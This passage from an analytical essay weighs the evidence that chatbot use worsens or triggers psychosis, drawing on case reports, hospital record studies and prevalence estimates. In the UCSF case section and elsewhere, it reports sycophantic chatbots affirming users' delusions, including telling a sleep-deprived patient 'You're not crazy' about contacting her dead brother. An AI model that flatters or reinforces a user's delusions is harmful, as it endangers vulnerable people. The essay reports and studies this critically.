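Some clinicians accept that the cases are real but dislike the label. James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told TIME that "psychosis" may be a misnomer, because these patients have "predominantly delusions" and not the full range of symptoms. He later suggested the term "AI delusional disorder" to Wired.

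MacCabe's objection fails by the standard Girgis uses, because any one kind of psychotic symptom is enough to count as psychosis. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, also doubt that "delusional disorder" fits. People with that diagnosis usually hold beliefs that could be true and can carry on with daily life, whereas many reported chatbot users had bizarre beliefs and severely disrupted lives. Tong and colleagues agree with MacCabe that hallucinations are uncommon in these cases. However, they rely heavily on news stories and court documents, which are unlikely to include delusions that caused little disruption.

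Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, warned against naming a condition too soon. Torous disliked the term "AI psychosis" but expected it to stay. By April 2026 he was objecting more specifically that people use it whenever AI is involved, which makes it harder to notice the few patients in whom AI may really have induced the illness. He would rather ask whether AI was the catalyst in each patient's case.

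Sakata has never defended the phrase "AI psychosis" very hard. He told Business Insider that it isn't a clinical term and that "we really just don't have the words" for what psychiatrists are seeing. With Slow Boring, he used "A.I.-aided psychosis". He has called "AI psychosis" useful shorthand that can mislead, and he prefers "psychosis with AI as an accelerant". An accelerant makes a fire spread but doesn't light it, so this wording fits the claim that chatbots worsen an episode better than the claim that they trigger one. The new phrase is a small retreat from "trigger", whether or not he intended it.

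Other psychiatrists use terms that leave the cause open. Sarma and his UCSF colleague Joseph Pierre say "AI-associated psychosis". Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, prefers "AI-associated delusions", which he called "perhaps a more agnostic term" in press coverage excerpted on Slashdot in March 2026. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), which MacCabe co-authored, also uses Morrin's term. It avoids the word "psychosis", which MacCabe objects to, and the causal claim that Sarma objects to.

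Preda instead proposed "AI-induced psychosis" as a preliminary syndrome. To qualify, a patient must have used a chatbot intensely before the symptoms began. The delusions usually centre on the AI companion, and the patient's mood may swing between elation and despair. Preda compares it to monomania, a nineteenth-century diagnosis for people fixated on one idea. Tong and colleagues also write "AI-induced" but say the term is descriptive, not causal, though physicians will probably read it as causal.

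No professional body appears to have adopted any of these names as a diagnosis. Psychiatric News Alert, the American Psychiatric Association's own news service, uses both "AI psychosis" (in the headline) and "AI-induced psychosis" (in the first sentence) in *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) puts the phrase in quotation marks. In January 2026 the psychiatrist Alexandre Hudon called it an "emerging shorthand" (*Reports of ‘AI psychosis’ in patients are emerging*). In October 2025, when there were no formal guidelines, Preda asked the main psychiatric and medical associations for them. The American Psychiatric Association was then preparing a general resource on AI in psychiatric practice for the following spring, according to the Medscape article on Awesome Capital.

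### Delusions about earlier technologies

Sakata raised one of the main objections himself. "Historically, delusions follow culture," he wrote in the thread. His examples were the CIA watching people in the 1950s, the television sending secret messages in the 1990s, and "ChatGPT chose me" in 2025. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, the psychologists Carlbring and Andersson (2025) regard "AI psychosis" as a familiar illness in a contemporary form, because people with psychosis have long worked books, films, radio and television into their delusions.

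The content of a delusion is weak evidence of its cause. A patient's belief that ChatGPT has chosen him is no more evidence that ChatGPT caused his psychosis than earlier patients' delusions about television were evidence that television caused theirs. As more people use chatbots, delusions about chatbots should become more common even if the number of psychotic people stays the same.

This objection is a much weaker reason to think that chatbots can't make an episode worse, and Carlbring and Andersson concede that interactivity may change the risk. Television is a one-way medium, so Torous can convincingly tell a patient that it isn't talking to them, but he can't say that of a chatbot because "AI really does talk to you". Preda adds that some chatbots keep information from earlier conversations, so if a user says on Monday that a coworker is sabotaging him, the chatbot may treat the sabotage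 as an established fact on Wednesday.

Morrin told Pharmaceutical Technology that people used to have delusions about technology and are now, for the first time, having delusions with it. One Hacker News reader recalled a possible earlier case, a college acquaintance who went into hospital in about 2002 after becoming absorbed in "much more primitive chatbots".

The internet is a closer comparison than television. Girgis says that patients at his early-psychosis clinic used to report that articles and videos reinforced their unusual ideas. He calls reinforcement by chatbots "quantitatively new" but very similar in kind, only faster and more humanlike. University of Michigan Health's *AI and psychosis* adds that people in online groups may push back on far-fetched claims. Sakata says only that chatbots speed up and intensify psychosis, so a difference of degree would be enough for his claim.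 This history doesn't show how large the difference is.

### Twelve cases and no comparison group

A more basic weakness of Sakata's count is that one doctor noticed the patients and decided which to include, and he had no comparison group. Thomas Pollak, another psychiatrist at King's College London, told TIME that some people in the field dismiss the whole idea as scaremongering.

That goes too far, because a report like Sakata's can show that such patients exist, that some are ill enough to need a hospital, and that a single doctor can meet a dozen of them in a few months. It also gives other doctors a reason to ask about chatbots. Warnings about drug side effects often start the same way, with a few doctors noticing something odd.

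Sakata's report can't show that chatbots made anyone ill, or that psychosis is becoming more common. A Hacker News reader asked for "hard data with a control group", to find out whether more people were becoming psychotic or the same number were using different tools. Suppose, hypothetically, that Sakata's twelve were among 120 psychotic patients, or 10%. If 10% of similar people without psychosis used chatbots just as heavily, twelve would be expected by coincidence. If only 2% did, heavy use would be five times as common among the patients, and that would need explaining. Sarma's idea could still explain it, because the illness might have driven the patients to the chatbots. Sakata would also need to know whether the illness or the heavy use came first.

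Coincidence could account for a fair number of cases in San Francisco. Many of the twelve were men aged 18 to 45 who worked in fields such as engineering, according to Business Insider. Such men probably use chatbots a lot anyway. According to figures from the research organization RAND cited in the Medscape article, 22% of people aged 18 to 21, when psychosis often begins, use chatbots for mental health advice.

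Other clinicians' impressions conflict, so they don't settle the matter. Torous expected a wave of patients when he read the news, but it never came. Pierre has seen "a handful" of cases at UCSF. Doctors at Vanderbilt noticed a rise in patients with AI-related delusions, which led them to search their hospital's records. Torous says that people aren't coming to hospital and saying "AI caused this", but a deluded person would rarely say so. A doctor as interested in chatbots as Sakata will also find more of these patients than most doctors will.

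## What case reports and hospital records show

### The UCSF case

The published case closest to Sakata's twelve comes from his department. In *You're Not Crazy*, Joseph Pierre, Karthik Sarma and two UCSF colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman who became psychotic for the first time while using ChatGPT heavily. The team had her chat logs and medical history. She may or may not be one of Sakata's patients.

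She worked in medicine and understood how language models work, though she had never used a chatbot. She took an antidepressant, as well as the stimulant methylphenidate for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Her relatives had a history of anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and the team mentions no psychosis among them.

After a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, she began using GPT-4o, partly for everyday questions. She also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had made an AI copy of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools"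 were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganized, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother.

These logs only partly fit Sakata's account. The woman apparently introduced the premise herself, after very little sleep, and the chatbot contradicted it. But its warnings had little effect compared with the encouragement that accompanied them.

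Her doctors stopped the stimulant and tried several antipsychotic drugs. After seven days she went home, free of delusions. Because so much changed at once, her recovery doesn't show which factor mattered. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to using ChatGPT, which she named "Alfred". It was running on GPT-5 by then, and she found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep while traveling by air, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also believed ChatGPT was "phishing" her. She spent three more days in hospital.

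Both episodes followed lost sleep, stimulant treatment and heavy chatbot use. The main difference was the chatbot's encouragement, which was largely absent when the second set of delusions arose. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. However, the second episode was mostly a return of the same delusion, and a delusion may return with less encouragement than it took to form. For the first episode, they conclude from the logs that ChatGPT played "a facilitating or mediating role" in forming the patient's delusions. That seems fair, but the case can't show whether she would have become psychotic that week without ChatGPT.

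Other case reports have the same difficulty. In *Machine madness*, Caldwell and Ho (2025) describe a patient at Dartmouth whose "AI psychosis" occurred alongside substance-induced psychosis. They submitted the report four days after Sakata's thread. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors rather than the primary cause. It also warns, much as Girgis did, that a chatbot's advice may conflict with the doctors'. The Danish student Østergaard described, who had no drug use or family history, remains the hardest case to explain by other causes.

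### The Vanderbilt records

Case reports can't show how often chatbots play each of these roles, because doctors write up the patients they find unusual. Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville looked for the answer in their hospital's records, and JAMA Psychiatry published their study on 7 October 2026. According to Psychiatric News Alert, 215,712 people received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having AI psychosis.

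In *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, an article for the Russian science site N+1, Лищук (2026) reports that researchers searched the records of more than 578,000 visits for words connected with AI and kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. That left 187 visits by 73 patients, whom the researchers sorted into three groups.

| Group | Patients | In a first episode of psychosis |
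|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use judged to have worsened symptoms | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

The researchers put 28 patients in the top row because they judged that a chatbot had worsened the patients' psychosis, so those patients are not evidence that chatbots do this. They based that judgement on clinical notes, using a rating system that nobody has validated clinically. Lee reports that Sheffield said the study can't establish whether AI use causes psychosis or makes it worse.

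In this group, the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing distorted ideas in 18 patients, become the object of the delusion in six and been a catalyst in three. Accounts differ on the remaining patient, whom Лищук lists as a "co-author" case and Lee as unclassified.

Seventeen of the 28 were in a first episode but only three were catalyst cases, so the researchers did not think the chatbot had started the illness in at least 14 of the first-episode patients. At least seven of the 18 amplifier cases must also have been first episodes. Torous, who helped devise these categories, told the Harvard Gazette that an amplifier worsens symptoms in patients with "a documented history of psychosis or delusions", which many people in a first episode would not have. The Vanderbilt team evidently used the word more loosely. Whether such a patient counts as an amplifier or a catalyst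 case may depend on whether somebody noticed and recorded slightly odd behavior the month before.

The high share of first episodes is more informative, because the study has comparison groups. The three groups did not differ significantly in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts. Doctors interview new patients at greater length, as Lee points out, and so may hear more about chatbots. But that should also have raised the share of first episodes among the neutral users, whose chatbot use was in the notes too, and only three of those 17 were in a first episode. The notes could still be biased in a subtler way, because a doctor with a new patient is looking for an explanation of the symptoms and may be readier to blame the chatbot than a doctor who can already attribute them to ten years of schizophrenia.

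Sheffield told Psychiatric News Alert that early psychosis is confusing and that people in it are "hungry for answers". This explanation is consistent with both Sakata's view that chatbots intensify an illness and Sarma's suggestion that the illness drives people to the chatbot, and both could be true of the same patient.

The researchers also noted that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. A little over half of the study period fell after the release, so about 16 cases would have come after it if they had been spread evenly. But chatbot use was growing anyway, and ChatGPT appears by name in the records of only about 15 of the 28 cases. The timing is compatible with sycophancy doing harm but is weak evidence for it.

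The bottom row of the table is relevant to Sakata's remark that delusions follow culture. Delusions about AI in patients with no recorded chatbot use were as common as "AI psychosis", though some of these patients may have used chatbots without telling anyone.

### Estimates of how common it is

The Vanderbilt figure of 0.013%, about 1 in 7,700, is a share of everyone who received mental health care, including people with conditions such as depression or anxiety. Iris Sommer, who was not involved in the study, thought the number of linked cases surprisingly small, according to Lee. But if, hypothetically, one in twenty of the patients had a psychotic disorder, the rate among psychotic patients would be about 0.26%, twenty times higher. Neither rate would count cases in which the doctor never asked about chatbot use.

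A Danish study gives a similar result. Østergaard and two colleagues searched the psychiatric records of the Central Denmark Region, which serves about 1.4 million people, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and likely misspellings generated by ChatGPT. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that nearly 54,000 patients had more than ten million notes between September 2022 and June 2025, and that 181 notes on 126 patients contained one of the words. Two researchers independently read those notes and found potentially harmful consequences in 38 patients, including suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Only eleven cases mainly involved delusions, or about 1 in 4,900 of all patients in the search. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

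The two hospital rates are close, but the studies share a weakness that could make both too low. Danish doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search found only patients who happened to mention them. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg". He also says that part of the rise over time is probably due to staff becoming more aware of the technology. If so, the notes do not reliably show how much the illness itself has increased.

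OpenAI can see conversations but not patients. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users, or 700 in every million, show possible signs of a psychosis- or mania-related emergency, as do 0.01% of messages. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) puts the worldwide total of such users in the hundreds of thousands, although it wrongly calls the weekly figure monthly.

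These are flags from a detection system, not diagnoses, and OpenAI warns that for rare conditions even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 100 in every million users are in such a state, and that the system catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, or about 600 people. It would then flag about 690 people, or 0.07% of users, but only 13% of those flagged would be ill. These error rates are hypothetical, and the real ones could make the true number higher or lower than the estimate. Even a perfect count would include people who were psychotic before they used ChatGPT, so it would not show how many people the product has made ill.

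An attempt to count cases among people in general is Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He asked his readers to take a survey without telling them its subject, and 4,156 did. They reported 77 cases of AI psychosis among people close to them, meaning themselves, family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends. Alexander assumed that this came to 150 people per reader:

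4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people, and 77 ÷ 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,000

Since chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. To check the method, he also asked how many of these people had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% and 1.2%, close to the known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. This check is useful because those results would also have been wrong if the guess of 150 had been far off. But people may easily miss a friend's delusions, or mistake an odd enthusiasm for one, whereas they know whether a friend is called Michael.

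Readers described 66 of the cases clearly enough for Alexander to classify them. Six did not seem psychotic. Of the other 60, 19 people had a psychotic illness before using AI, 19 had major risk factors, 16 had only picked up eccentric ideas, and six had become fully psychotic with no known risk factor. He based his strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year on those last six, a tenth of the 60.

The strict estimate excludes most of Sakata's twelve patients, since many had risk factors. The two groups of 19 resemble his patients more closely, and together they imply a rate of roughly 1 in 16,000 a year. These estimates rely on laypeople's descriptions of their friends, collected from the readers of one blog, and Alexander offers the result only as an order of magnitude.

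More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told The New York Times about their experiences with chatbots, which were mostly negative, according to a January 2026 summary by Becker's Behavioral Health. In the previous year, one forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento had evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges, and AI had intensified delusions in two of them before the crime. These accounts are useful testimony about what can happen, but they can't show how often it happens, because clinicians with a striking case have more reason to talk to a reporter. The same case can also appear in more than one report. One psychiatrist described a healthcare professional on ADHD medication who thought her dead brother was communicating through a chatbot, which is almost certainly the UCSF case.

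### Twelve patients and twenty-eight

Sakata's count looks high compared with the hospital records. He reported twelve inpatients in a little over seven months, or about 1.6 a month, while records from Vanderbilt, a large medical centre, yielded 28 patients in more than three years. Part of the difference comes from the dates, because only four of the Vanderbilt cases came before GPT-4o. The other 24 fell within about 23 months, or roughly one a month. That is not far from Sakata's rate, even though Vanderbilt's figure covers a whole institution and his covers only one doctor's patients.

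The biggest reason is probably omissions in the notes. Sakata heard about chatbot use directly from patients and relatives. The Vanderbilt search could find a patient only if a clinician had learned about the chatbot and recorded it in words that the search covered. It would have missed a note that a young man "was up all night on his phone". Becker's Behavioral Health reports that one Vanderbilt psychologist told the Times about seven patients in a single year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. That is more than half the number of patients per year that the search found across the entire centre after GPT-4o came out. Such patients may have been concentrated in one clinic, or other clinicians may have been missing them or not recording them.

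The number of cases also depends on the criteria. The Vanderbilt team required a diagnosed psychotic disorder and a judgement that the chatbot had made things worse. They would have had 56 patients instead of 28 if they had counted everyone with delusions about AI. Sakata has never published his criteria. He evidently thought that AI had contributed in all twelve cases, but a second doctor reading the same charts might have judged its effect neutral in a few of them.

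The two doctors also drew on different populations. Sakata worked on a psychiatric ward, where psychotic patients are concentrated, in a city where many people build and use AI. Most people in the Vanderbilt total were presumably never psychotic. At Alexander's loose rate, San Francisco's population of about 800,000 would have around 80 cases a year, most of them not severe enough for a hospital. On that estimate, twelve admissions to one doctor would be a lot, but possible.

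Chance may also help explain the count of twelve. If residents on busy wards saw an average of five such patients each over those seven months, about one resident in 180 would see twelve or more by chance alone. That resident would also be the most likely to write a thread about it, since doctors who had seen one such patient or none had little to post.

The two counts are compatible. Sakata's probably overstates how many such cases a typical psychiatrist saw in 2025, and Vanderbilt's almost certainly understates how many of its patients had discussed their delusions with a chatbot. To measure the rate reliably, a hospital would have to ask every newly admitted psychotic patient the same questions about AI.

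### Reading the conversations

None of these studies can reliably show whether the delusion or the heavy chatbot use came first. The chat-log study that Sarma's group is running with Stanford University may help. It compares the conversations of patients at UCSF's psychiatry and behavioural health clinics with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, and covers depression, mania and other illnesses as well as psychosis. Sarma wants to know, for example, whether people use different words or talk more when they are ill. He told UCSF that he hopes to find markers in the logs that could predict a crisis. Companies might then use these markers to restrict access or, for children, to alert parents.

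The medical records set this study apart. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who had volunteered because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and some had already told their stories to the press. Such logs show how a delusional conversation develops, but without a clinical history, a researcher may not know, for example, that the user had stopped taking medication the week before.

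The UCSF–Stanford study will also have gaps. It relies on patients who agree to share private conversations, and those who think the hospital is spying on them are unlikely to agree. The logs may also omit ideas that had been growing for months before the patient started typing. Even if the logs show heavy use before the first strange message, sleeplessness or early mania could have caused both. In its fall 2026 issue, UCSF Magazine described the team as still inviting patients and reported no results.
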